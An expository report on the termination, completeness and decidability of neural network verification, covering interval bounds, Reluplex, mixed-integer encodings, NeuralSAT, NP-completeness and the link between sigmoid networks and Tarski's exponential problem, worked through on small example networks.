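# Termination and δ-completeness in neural network verification over the real numbers

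## What does a network verifier decide?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a chosen set. It grew out of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Researchers have studied robustness more than any other property, because a small change to an input can make a network give the wrong output. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a well-known case in which a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a tiny change to the image. Testing cannot rule out such cases, because it covers only finitely many inputs and the set usually contains infinitely many.

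A proof of this kind never covers everything one would want from a network. For example, nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a cat, which is a large part of why people train networks to recognize cats. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) and *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) both start from this limit. One can still state a partial requirement, such as that small changes to one particular cat picture must not change its label. A verifier is a program that takes a network and such a requirement and looks for either a proof that the network meets the requirement or an input that violates it.

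### The network as a function

A feedforward network is a chain of layers with no loops. Each layer takes a list of numbers z, computes Wz + b from a fixed table of weights W and a fixed list of biases b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. Three activation functions matter most here:

- ReLU (rectified linear unit): ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- sigmoid: σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
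- hyperbolic tangent: tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z))

The graph of ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves whose formulas contain the exponential function. Sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1, and tanh's lie between −1 and 1. None of the three functions decreases as z grows, and the interval method below relies on this.

Bollig takes the weights and biases to be fractions, so that a program can read the network exactly, and lets the inputs range over all real numbers. The network is then a function from lists of real numbers to lists of real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) stress in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a network running on a computer rounds its intermediate results and so computes a slightly different function. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the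 network's answer.

Anderson and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. It has a single input x, two hidden ReLU units and two scores:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1)
h₂ = max(0, 2x + 1)
s₀ = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1
s₁ = −h₁ + h₂ + 2

At x = 0 the hidden units are 0 and 1, so the scores are 2 and 3 and the network outputs class 1. (The paper mistakenly gives the scores as 1 and 3.) At x = 2 the scores are 8 and 6 and the network outputs class 0, so the output changes somewhere between the two inputs.

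### The query

A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a property. The usual region is a ball around a given input x₀, the set of all x at distance at most ε from x₀. If distance means the largest change to any single entry, the ball is a box. In Albarghouthi's example, the input is a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel may get brighter or darker by up to 0.1, so the region is a box in 784 dimensions. *Local robustness* is the property that the network assigns the required class to every input in the region.

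One number per input captures how safely the property holds there. For a required class K, the *margin* is

F(x) = s_K(x) − (the highest score among the other classes at x).

F(x) is above 0 exactly when class K scores strictly higher than every other class. The property therefore holds on a region when F is above 0 throughout it, so the verifier searches the region for an x with F(x) ≤ 0. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) write every query in this existential form. They call a query satisfiable (SAT) if such an input exists, which here means the network is not robust on the region, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if none exists.

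The question can also be stated as a minimisation problem. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes a verifier as a program that looks for the smallest score differences over the region; if all of them are positive, the network is robust there. The two versions give the same answer on the regions used in practice, because these are closed and bounded, and a continuous function reaches its minimum on such a region.

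In the small network, let the required class be 1. The unit h₂ enters both scores with the same weight, so it drops out of the difference:

F(x) = s₁ − s₀ = (−h₁ + h₂ + 2) − (2h₁ + h₂ + 1) = 1 − 3h₁ = 1 − 3·max(0, x − 1).

The margin is 1 for every x up to 1, then falls by 3 per unit of x and reaches 0 at x = 4/3. So the network is robust on [−1, 1] but not on [−1, 2], as Anderson and colleagues say.

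At x = 4/3 both scores are 16/3, and conventions differ on how to treat a tie. Anderson and colleagues require the winning score to be strictly higher, so a tie is a counterexample. Szász and colleagues require only a difference of at least 0, so a tie is safe. Bollig's classifier assigns a tied input to the class with the lowest number, so 4/3 goes to class 0 and violates the requirement, though the same tie would be safe if class 0 were the required class. The choice of convention changes the answer only when the smallest margin over the region is exactly 0, but much of the theory depends on that case. This report uses the strict convention from here on, so F(x) ≤ 0 is a violation.

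Requirements other than robustness take the same form. Albarghouthi describes one for a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders. If the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1500. The quantity to keep above 0 is then 1500 minus that score.

### The possible answers

A verifier can answer *verified*, which asserts that no input in the region violates the property, or return a *counterexample*, an input that does. It can also report *unknown*, which means that the method ran to its end without reaching a conclusion. If the user's time limit runs out first, the result is a *timeout*, which leaves open whether any amount of extra time would have produced an answer.

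The field's annual competition penalises a wrong answer much more heavily than no answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool earned 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated" and nothing for an unknown, a timeout or a crash. It lost 150 points for an incorrect result, as many as fifteen correct results earn. The organisers generally do not know the true answer in advance, so when tools disagree, they require the tool that claims a violation to prove it by producing the input. This is sensible because one run of the network can check a proposed counterexample, whereas no single run can check a claim about a whole region.

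Four terms describe what one can guarantee about such answers.

- A verifier is *sound* if every "verified" verdict is true.
- It *terminates* if it stops after finitely many steps on every query, with no time limit to cut it short.
- It is *complete* if, for every query, it stops with the correct exact answer.
- A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finite time.

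Decidability is a property of the problem, while the other three are properties of a particular program. A tool may be incomplete even when the problem is decidable, because its makers chose speed over exactness. But if a complete verifier exists for some class of networks, the problem is decidable for that class, because the verifier is itself an algorithm that decides it. δ-completeness, which Anderson and colleagues claim for their own algorithm, is a weaker guarantee than completeness that tolerates an error of a chosen size δ.

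Papers use "complete" in several senses. Isac and colleagues call an algorithm complete if it always terminates, and sound if its SAT and UNSAT answers are both correct. Their "sound and complete" together is therefore equivalent to "complete" in the list above. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) use similar definitions in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. Their complete verifier produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time, and soundness means that the proofs are valid and the counterexamples genuine.

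Szász and colleagues use a much weaker definition of completeness. They call a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true, and they don't specify what it must do when the property is false. They point out an odd consequence. A program that only searches for a bad input, running the network as deployed, and answers "true" if it finds none is complete, because a robust network has no bad input to find. The program is still unsound, because failing to find a bad input doesn't prove that none exists.

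*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a 2019 survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues, uses "complete" in two senses. Its introduction uses the word much as Szász and colleagues do. Its formal definition, a few pages later, instead requires that the solver never return "unknown" and never report a false violation. The survey lists termination as a separate requirement, so a program that runs forever on some query would satisfy this definition of completeness. Another survey, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), explains completeness as the absence of false alarms. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this ambiguity by naming soundness, completeness and termination before it calls its algorithm a decision procedure. A reader who sees only "sound and complete" should check whether the paper also promises that the program stops.

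### Interval bounds, and why a loose one settles nothing

Calculating with intervals instead of single numbers is the proof method that needs the least computation. An *interval extension* of a function is a rule that takes a box of inputs and returns an interval containing every value the function takes on that box. For a network, one builds the extension layer by layer.

If an entry z lies between l and u, multiplying it by a positive weight c gives the interval [cl, cu], and multiplying it by a negative weight gives [cu, cl]. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends separately bounds a weighted sum. In matrix form, with W⁺ for the positive weights and W⁻ for the negative ones, the lower end of Wz + b is W⁺l + W⁻u + b and the upper end is W⁺u + W⁻l + b. The activations ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so each sends [l, u] to the interval between its values at l and at u. Since every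 step keeps all the possible values inside the interval, the last interval contains every value of F on the region. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks this method, interval bound propagation, as the fastest and loosest of the main ways to bound a network.

The final interval [L, U] proves the property if L > 0, because F is then positive on the whole region. If U ≤ 0, every input in the region is a counterexample. If L ≤ 0 < U, the result is inconclusive, because the interval may contain values that the network never produces. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the rule adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and returns [−1, 1], because it bounds each quantity separately without accounting for their dependence on the same x.

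The small network suffers from exactly this. On [−1, 1], where the margin is 1 at every point, the calculation runs as follows:

- x − 1 lies in [−2, 0], so h₁ is 0.
- 2x + 1 lies in [−1, 3], so h₂ lies in [0, 3].
- s₀ = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 lies in [1, 4], and s₁ = −h₁ + h₂ + 2 lies in [2, 5].
- F = s₁ − s₀ lies in [2 − 4, 5 − 1] = [−2, 4].

To reach the value −2, h₂ would have to be 0 in one score and 3 in the other at the same input, which no x can produce. The network is robust with room to spare, so a tool that reported a violation because L = −2 would be wrong. A bound above 0 proves robustness, but a bound below 0 may only be the result of a crude calculation, so the right output here is "unknown". Liu and colleagues make the same point about sets of outputs, where an overestimate of what the network can produce may extend outside the permitted set even though every actual output lies inside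 it.

Subtracting the scores algebraically before applying the rule fixes this particular case, because h₂ cancels and the interval for F = 1 − 3h₁ is exact. In deeper networks the same loss also occurs between hidden layers, where an activation function keeps the terms from simply cancelling. The general remedy is to split the region into smaller pieces and bound each one separately, which is the idea behind branch and bound. How small the pieces must be depends on the margin.

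Three regions for the small network, with class 1 required throughout, make this concrete. They differ only in their right-hand end.

| Region | Smallest margin | Is there an x with F(x) ≤ 0? | Width at which interval bounds prove the last piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = [−1, 1.3] | 0.1 | no | below 0.05 |
| B = [−1, 1.333] | 0.001 | no | below 0.0005 |
| C = [−1, 4/3] | 0 | yes, the tie at x = 4/3 | none |

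The last column comes from bounding the two scores separately, as in the calculation above, on a piece of width w that ends at the region's right-hand end u. If the piece is short, the rule gives a lower bound of u + 4 − 2w for s₁ and an upper bound of 4u for s₀, so the lower bound on F is 4 − 3u − 2w. The true minimum on the piece is F(u) = 4 − 3u, which is 2w higher. Region A has a margin of 0.1, so a piece narrower than 0.05 gives a positive bound. Region B needs pieces a hundred times narrower. In region C the bound is −2w, which is below 0 however narrow the piece is. Subtracting the scores before bounding them proves A and B in one step but gives [0, 1] on C. The lower end of that interval is not above 0, and we cannot tell from the interval alone whether F reaches 0.

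Queries with a true violation also get harder as the smallest margin approaches 0. On [−1, 2] the counterexamples fill the interval from 4/3 to 2, more than a fifth of the region, and a few random guesses will probably hit one. If the region ends at 1.334 instead, they fill a strip less than 0.0007 wide, and in C there is only one. Crude bounds can be enough when the smallest margin is well above 0, and there are usually many counterexamples to find when it is well below 0.

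## Which networks can be decided exactly?

An algorithm can decide every query about a ReLU network in which linear inequalities describe both the input region and the property. For example, the region can be a box, and the property can be that class K outscores class j. One such algorithm divides the query into finitely many cases and solves each with a standard method.

### Fixing the phase of every ReLU

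A ReLU with input z and output h has two phases. It is *active* if z ≥ 0, in which case h = z, and *inactive* if z ≤ 0, in which case h = 0. At z = 0 it is in both phases, and both give h = 0.

If we guess a phase for every ReLU in the network, each max(0, z) becomes a linear equation, together with an inequality that holds exactly when the guess is right. This gives a *linear program*, the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, or that minimise a weighted sum subject to them. The simplex method solves linear programs in finitely many steps. A network with n ReLUs allows at most 2ⁿ guesses, so a verifier can go through all of them. For each guess, it solves one linear program per competing class, because any competing class can cause a violation. If one of these linear programs has a solution, that solution contains a counterexample. If none has,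 the property holds, because every input in the region is covered by at least one guess.

The small network from the previous section has two ReLUs and so four cases. On a region [−1, u] with u above 1 they are:

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs | Margin F |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 to −1/2 | 1 |
| inactive | active | −1/2 to 1 | 1 |
| active | active | 1 to u | 4 − 3x |
| active | inactive | none | – |

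The smallest margin is 4 − 3u, and finding it takes the same work on regions A, B and C, however small the margin is.

Checking every case is infeasible for a network of useful size, since 300 ReLUs give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. The methods below all rely on the same finite list of cases but differ in how they avoid checking most of them.

### Reluplex

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method in *Reluplex* so that it can wait as long as possible before fixing a ReLU as active or inactive. They built it to check 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

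The simplex method keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable. Equations express some of the variables, the *basic* ones, in terms of the others. All values start at 0, which satisfies the equations but may violate the bounds, and the method then repairs one bound at a time. An *update* changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic ones. A *pivot* solves one equation for a different variable, which swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one. Suppose a basic variable is below its lower bound, and no other variable in its equation can change to increase it without violating a bound. Then the basic variable already has the largest value that the bounds on the other variables permit, so the problem has no solution.

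Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and temporarily allows f ≠ max(0, b). Once all bounds hold, it picks a pair that violates f = max(0, b) and changes either b or f to restore the equality. This may violate a bound elsewhere, which simplex moves then repair.

Katz and colleagues work through a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y. Its equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂, and the query asks for an x in [0, 1] with y in [0.5, 1]. (They describe the output as always identical to the input. The equations actually give the absolute value of x, which is the same thing on [0, 1].)

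| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

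The search ends with a solution at x = 0.5, and it never had to guess a phase.

Repairs alone might go on forever, each one undoing another. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and *splits* on it when the count passes a fixed limit, which was five in the experiments. A split creates two subproblems, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. The 2017 split rule only changes the bounds on b, which isn't enough for the completeness proof because f could still differ from b in the active case. A later version of the calculus adds the equation f = b in the active case and f = 0 in the inactive case.

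With that correction, the program terminates for three reasons. It makes finitely many simplex pivots between two ReLU repairs if it uses a suitable pivot rule, such as Bland's. It repairs each ReLU only finitely many times before splitting on it. No branch can split on the same ReLU twice, so the tree of subproblems is at most n levels deep.

A SAT answer is sound because the procedure returns it only when every equation, bound and ReLU rule holds. For UNSAT, Katz and colleagues show that each step preserves any solution in at least one branch. Pivots don't change which values satisfy the equations, and a split leaves each solution in the branch that matches its ReLU phase. A branch that contains a solution cannot fail, so if all branches fail, no solution exists.

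In practice Reluplex examined a tiny part of the tree. As the search narrows the bounds on b, many ReLUs turn out to have only one possible phase, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled the rest. They proved the requirement from the previous section, that the score for doing nothing stay below 1500, for 41 of the 45 networks with about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing in total. The search timed out on the other four. Proofs can also take much longer for larger regions. At the hardest of five inputs tested for robustness, the proof took 6 seconds for a box of radius 0.01 and about four hours for one of radius 0.1, presumably because more ReLUs can take either phase in a larger box.

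### Mixed-integer programs and branch and bound

A *mixed-integer linear program* is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and commercial solvers for such programs existed long before anyone wanted to verify networks. Katz and colleagues give an encoding with two on/off variables per ReLU, and since these always add up to 1, a single variable d is enough. Let d be 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive, and let M be a number at least as large as |z| can get on the region. The constraints are:

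h ≥ 0
h ≤ M·d
z ≤ M·d
−M·(1 − d) ≤ z − h ≤ M·(1 − d)

When d = 1, the last line forces h = z, and the others add only h ≥ 0 and upper limits that have no effect. When d = 0, the first three lines force h = 0 and z ≤ 0, and the last has no further effect. This works only if M is large enough. If z could exceed M somewhere in the region, the constraints would exclude inputs that the network accepts, and the solver might wrongly report a proof. On a bounded region, interval bounds give a safe value for M.

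The solver first lets every d take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If that program has no solution, neither does the original one. If every d in its solution is a whole number, the solver is done. Otherwise it picks a d with a fractional value and solves two subproblems, one with d = 0 and one with d = 1. Each level of this tree fixes one more d, so no branch is longer than n. Katz and colleagues tried the solver Gurobi on eight simple queries with a limit of four hours. It solved three of them within about a second and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Solvers and encodings have both changed since 2017, so we can infer little from this comparison about how they rank today.

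Branch and bound over phases explores the same kind of tree but replaces most of the linear programs with bounds that are faster to compute. At each node it calculates a lower bound on F for the phases fixed so far. If the bound is above 0, the node is closed. Otherwise the procedure picks an undecided ReLU and splits on it. Splitting must end by depth n, but the procedure may still not have an answer. On region C, once both ReLUs are active and x lies in [1, 4/3], bounding the two scores separately with intervals gives a lower bound of −2/3 on F, and no ReLU is left to split. A linear program on the same piece returns the true minimum, 0. To be complete, the procedure needs such an exact calculation wherever all phases are fixed and the faster bound doesn't close the node.

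### Splitting inputs instead of phases

A verifier can also cut the input region in half and bound the network's output on each half. This method applies to any activation function because it does not use phases, but it can fail to terminate on region C.

Region C satisfies the non-strict property F ≥ 0, with equality at x = 4/3. Under the strict convention, that point is a violation, so a search could end by finding it. Phase splitting proves the non-strict property at once, because the three non-empty cases have minima 1, 1 and 0, none of which is below 0.

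Suppose the procedure repeatedly halves the input region and bounds each score separately. After k halvings, the last piece has width w = (7/3)/2ᵏ. From the third halving on, this piece lies inside [1, 4/3] and its lower bound on F is −2w. Its neighbour of the same width has the lower bound +w, so the property is proved there. Each further round therefore proves the property on one half of the remaining piece and fails on the other half. After 50 halvings, the remaining bound is about −4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The bound stays negative after any number of halvings, so the procedure never proves the property on the whole region, even though the property holds.

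The loose bound is part of the problem. On region C, subtracting the scores before bounding them would prove F ≥ 0 without any split. That shortcut usually doesn't work for deeper networks, where termination is guaranteed only by dividing the problem into finitely many cases and solving each one exactly.

"Exact" here means arithmetic with fractions. The weights, the biases and the solution that the simplex method finds are all fractions, so a program can store 4/3 as a pair of whole numbers and confirm that 4 − 3 · (4/3) is 0. Ordinary computer arithmetic has to round 4/3, and even the smallest rounding error could make a minimum of 0 come out positive or negative. But Katz and colleagues estimate that precise arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and they wrote Reluplex with rounded arithmetic, so the soundness proof covers the method but not the program they ran.

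### Learning from failed branches

A branch often fails because of just a few of its phases, and the same few will make other branches fail too. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* presents NeuralSAT, a verifier that records these combinations of phases. It adapts DPLL(T), a search method that combines a solver for true/false formulas with a solver for a particular theory, here linear arithmetic.

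A state of the search consists of a list M of phases assumed so far and a set of *clauses*. A clause is a list of phase statements of which at least one must be true. The search moves from state to state by six rules:

- *Decide* guesses the phase of an undecided ReLU, which opens a new level in M.
- *Unit propagation* applies when all but one of the statements in a clause are false. It adds the remaining one to M.
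- *Theory propagation* adds a phase that the linear constraints force.
- *Learn* adds a clause that follows from the existing clauses and the constraints.
- *Backjump* applies when M makes a clause false. It returns to an earlier level and adds a phase there that a learned clause forces.
- *Fail* answers UNSAT when M makes a clause false and contains no guesses.

The paper's worked example has inputs x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2], hidden units x₃ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1) and x₄ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and output x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1. The property is x₅ ≤ 0. NeuralSAT first guesses that x₄ is inactive. Then x₅ = −x₃ − 1 is at most −1, so this branch contains no violation. The tool learns the clause "x₄ is active" and jumps back to level 0, where it adds that phase as a fact. With x₁ + x₂ above 1, the input of x₃ is at least 0.5, so x₃ must be active too. The output is then 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂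 − 3, which is at most −0.5, so this branch contains no violation either. Since no guess is left to undo, NeuralSAT returns UNSAT after one guess, without checking all four combinations of active and inactive units separately.

Counting the phases at each level of M shows why such a search always ends. In the example, the counts are (0), (0, 1), (1), (2). These lists can be ordered like words in a dictionary, by the first place where they differ, with a shorter list before its extensions. Every move that changes M leads to a later list. A guess adds a number at the end, a propagated phase raises the last number, and a backjump deletes the later levels but raises the number at an earlier one. Only finitely many lists exist because the numbers never add up to more than n. Learning leaves M unchanged, but n ReLUs allow only finitely many different clauses, so the search still ends if it never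 learns the same clause twice. The paper's own sketch uses the total number of undecided ReLUs, which a backjump can increase, and cites a 2006 article by Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli for the complete proof.

Both answers are also correct. Each learned clause follows from the original problem, so adding it doesn't change the set of solutions. If M contains no guesses, everything in it follows from the problem, so a false clause means that the problem has no solution. If the search stops in any other state, every ReLU has a phase, no clause is false, and the linear program for those phases has a solution, which is a counterexample. Together with termination, this makes the method complete in the sense defined earlier.

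The proof covers a slightly simpler method than the one the tool uses, because the tool sometimes restarts the search and keeps only the learned clauses. The paper states that termination still holds. Restarts cannot prevent termination if the search learns a new clause between one restart and the next, because there are only finitely many clauses to learn.

### Why the worst case stays exponential

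All of these methods may still need on the order of 2ⁿ steps, and probably no method can avoid this kind of growth entirely. Katz and colleagues prove that exact verification of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, which means that a program can quickly confirm that a violation exists if it is given a suitable hint, and that every other problem with this property can be quickly translated into network verification. Those problems include many that people have failed to solve quickly for decades. A fast method for all ReLU networks would give fast methods for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist.

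The hint is a violating input, which we can check by running the network once. The hint must also be short enough to write down. A short enough input exists because, if the linear program for the right phases has a solution, it has one made of reasonably short fractions.

The translation starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three statements each. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not r" becomes 1 − r. For the clause "p or q or not r", a single ReLU calculates

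y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + (1 − r))).

If at least one of the three statements is true, their sum is at least 1, the ReLU outputs 0, and y = 1. If all three are false, y = 0. The network adds up the y values of all m clauses, and the query is whether some input makes this sum equal m. Such an input exists exactly if some choice of values satisfies every clause.

This only works if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a verification query also allows every number in between. Katz and colleagues therefore add two ReLUs per input to compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this condition doesn't exclude any x between 0 and 1. At x = 1/2, for instance, the result is 0, which is allowed. Requiring the result to be exactly ε fixes this, because only x = 0 and x = 1 then satisfy the condition.

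An NP-complete problem is still decidable, although deciding it may take a long time. NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks, and particular networks can be far easier to verify, as the ACAS Xu proofs show for networks with 300 ReLUs.

### Richer properties, and polynomials

Some requirements involve more than one search for a bad input, such as the requirement that every possible output comes from some input. This combines "for every" with "there is", so it does not have the form of a verification query. Bollig shows that such questions about ReLU networks are decidable too, because one can quickly translate each network into *linear real arithmetic*, the language of statements built from linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is".

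One proof that linear real arithmetic is decidable represents each real number as an infinite string of binary digits and uses Büchi automata, which are machines with finitely many states that read infinite strings. Such a machine can check an addition because it only has to store the carry. "Or" and "not" correspond to standard operations on machines, and "there is an x" corresponds to deleting x's row of digits. The statement is true exactly if the final machine accepts some string, and a program can test whether it does.

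Many natural requirements multiply variables together, which linear arithmetic does not allow. A ball in the ordinary Euclidean distance is the set where a sum of squares is at most ε², and a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. In 1948, Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that covers these cases. It decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison, the logical connectives, "for every" and "there is". The algorithm removes "for every" and "there is" step by step. For example, it can replace "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" with the equivalent condition b² − 4c ≥ 0. Once it has removed them all, only comparisons of known numbers are left. Verification therefore remains decidable if the activations are piecewise polynomial, such as ReLU or x², and polynomial inequalities describe the region and the property.

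The known algorithms are extremely slow in the worst case. The usual one, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, may take on the order of 2 to the power 2ⱽ steps for V variables, and a direct translation of a network has a variable for every ReLU. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives a way to keep the ReLUs out of that second exponent. Its first method, VerSAILLE, turns a safety proof for a vehicle's controller into a query about a network, and its second, Mosaic, answers the query. Mosaic replaces the polynomial constraints with looser, piecewise linear ones and passes the result to an ordinary verifier for linear properties. Whenever that verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic takes the surrounding region on which every ReLU stays in the same phase. The network is linear there, so an exact solver can check the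 original polynomial constraints with only the inputs as variables.

For piecewise linear networks with given ranges for all inputs and outputs, Mosaic provably returns "unsafe" exactly if some input within those ranges violates the property. The property can be any property in real arithmetic. For N ReLUs, I inputs and M inequalities, the worst-case number of steps is on the order of 2 to the power M + N + 2ᴵ, compared with 2 to the power M + 2ᴺ⁺ᴵ for the direct translation. With three inputs and 270 ReLUs, the size of the largest networks verified, the exponents are M + 278 and M + 2²⁷³.

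Teuber and colleagues examined eight vertical collision avoidance networks, considering only intruders in level flight, and found two safe and six unsafe. For one of the safe networks, the linear approximation alone had produced false counterexamples that only the exact check could rule out.

The paper states that verification is decidable for piecewise polynomial networks but offers no comparably efficient algorithm for them. Its overview of network classes lists no decidability result for the wider class that contains sigmoid. The formula for sigmoid uses the exponential function, which Tarski's theorem does not cover.

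## Why can exact answers fail for smooth activations?

This gap in Tarski's theorem does not by itself make sigmoid networks impossible to verify. People often confuse three claims about a problem of this kind:

- It is *undecidable* if someone has proved that no algorithm answers every instance correctly.
- It is *not known to be decidable* if nobody has found such an algorithm and nobody has proved that none exists.
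- It is *decidable but hard* if an algorithm exists but takes impractically long on some instances.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is decidable but hard. It is not known to be decidable for sigmoid and tanh networks in general. In 2023, Isac and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on such networks.

### Sine makes real arithmetic undecidable

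Adding a single function, such as sine, to real arithmetic can make it undecidable. In 1968 Daniel Richardson published undecidability results for expressions built from real arithmetic, sine, the exponential function and the constants π and ln 2. A shorter proof now exists that needs only sine.

A formula can define π as the only zero of sine between 3 and 4, and sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number. Formulas with sine can therefore state that an equation such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether such a solution exists. An algorithm that decided every formula of real arithmetic with sine could do this, so no such algorithm exists.

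The argument uses sine on the entire real line. On a bounded interval, sin(πx) is zero at only finitely many integers, which a program could try one by one. So the proof does not cover networks with bounded input regions, even if their activations are sine.

Undecidability for sigmoid cannot be proved by writing a formula that singles out the whole numbers. In the 1990s Alex Wilkie proved that any condition on a single real number x, written with arithmetic and the exponential function, holds on a finite collection of points and intervals. The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points, so no such condition can single them out. However, Wilkie's theorem does not give an algorithm for deciding whether statements of this kind are true.

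### Tarski's exponential problem

Tarski asked whether real arithmetic stays decidable when one adds the function eˣ. The question has been open since the 1950s. In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Wilkie showed that the extended arithmetic is decidable if *Schanuel's conjecture* is true.

Roughly, Schanuel's conjecture is that the only algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials are those that follow from e^(a+b) = eᵃ·eᵇ. More exactly, take n numbers z₁, …, zₙ such that no sum of integer multiples of them is 0 unless every multiplier is 0. The conjecture is that among the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ there are at least n that together satisfy no polynomial equation with integer coefficients, apart from the trivial 0 = 0.

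The conjecture was proved for n = 1 in 1882, but very little is known for n = 2. For example, if z₁ = 1 and z₂ = e, the four numbers are 1, e, e and eᵉ, and the conjecture implies that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients relates e and eᵉ. Nobody has even proved that eᵉ is irrational.

Such coincidences matter because an algorithm must recognise when a number is exactly 0. Suppose a program calculates the margin of a sigmoid network at one input, to more and more digits. A non-zero digit eventually appears if the margin is not 0, but otherwise the program prints zeros forever, and no finite number of them proves a tie. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, points out that for some activations it might be impossible to determine which output is the largest. With a ReLU network and a rational input, one run in exact arithmetic finds the largest output or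 shows a tie.

If Schanuel's conjecture is true, every exact equality of this kind has an algebraic reason. A program can then search for that reason while calculating digits to look for a difference, and one of the two processes must end. Macintyre and Wilkie found a weaker condition that is equivalent to decidability. Given n equations in n unknowns and one further expression g, all polynomials in the unknowns and their exponentials, a program must be able to calculate a positive number η such that, at every non-degenerate solution of the equations, g is either exactly 0 or more than η away from 0. With such a bound, finitely many digits are enough to decide whether g is 0. On a closed bounded region, only the zero-margin case needs either assumption.

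### From networks to the exponential function

Isac and colleagues proved that Tarski's problem is equivalent to a verification problem for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, defined as ln(max(0, x) + 1).

One direction is a translation of queries into formulas. For each unit, write x for its input and y for its output. The activations then become equations:

- sigmoid: (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ
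- tanh: (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)·y = eˣ − e⁻ˣ
- NLReLU: eʸ = max(0, x) + 1

The weighted sums between layers are already linear equations, and ReLU splits into its two phases as before. The resulting formula has a solution exactly when the query has one, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would verify all of these networks. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) had already used this translation for sigmoid networks. Together, the translation and Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem imply that exact verification of sigmoid and tanh networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds.

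### From the exponential function back to networks

Conversely, Isac and colleagues show how one could use a complete verifier for networks with all four activations to decide real arithmetic with the exponential function. A network multiplies unknown values only by fixed weights, so the main task is to express the product of two unknowns.

The construction begins with the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1, the inverse functions of sigmoid and tanh are

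σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x)
2·tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)

Subtracting the second from the first removes ln(1 − x) and leaves ln x − ln(1 + x). NLReLU supplies the missing ln(1 + x), which gives

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1).

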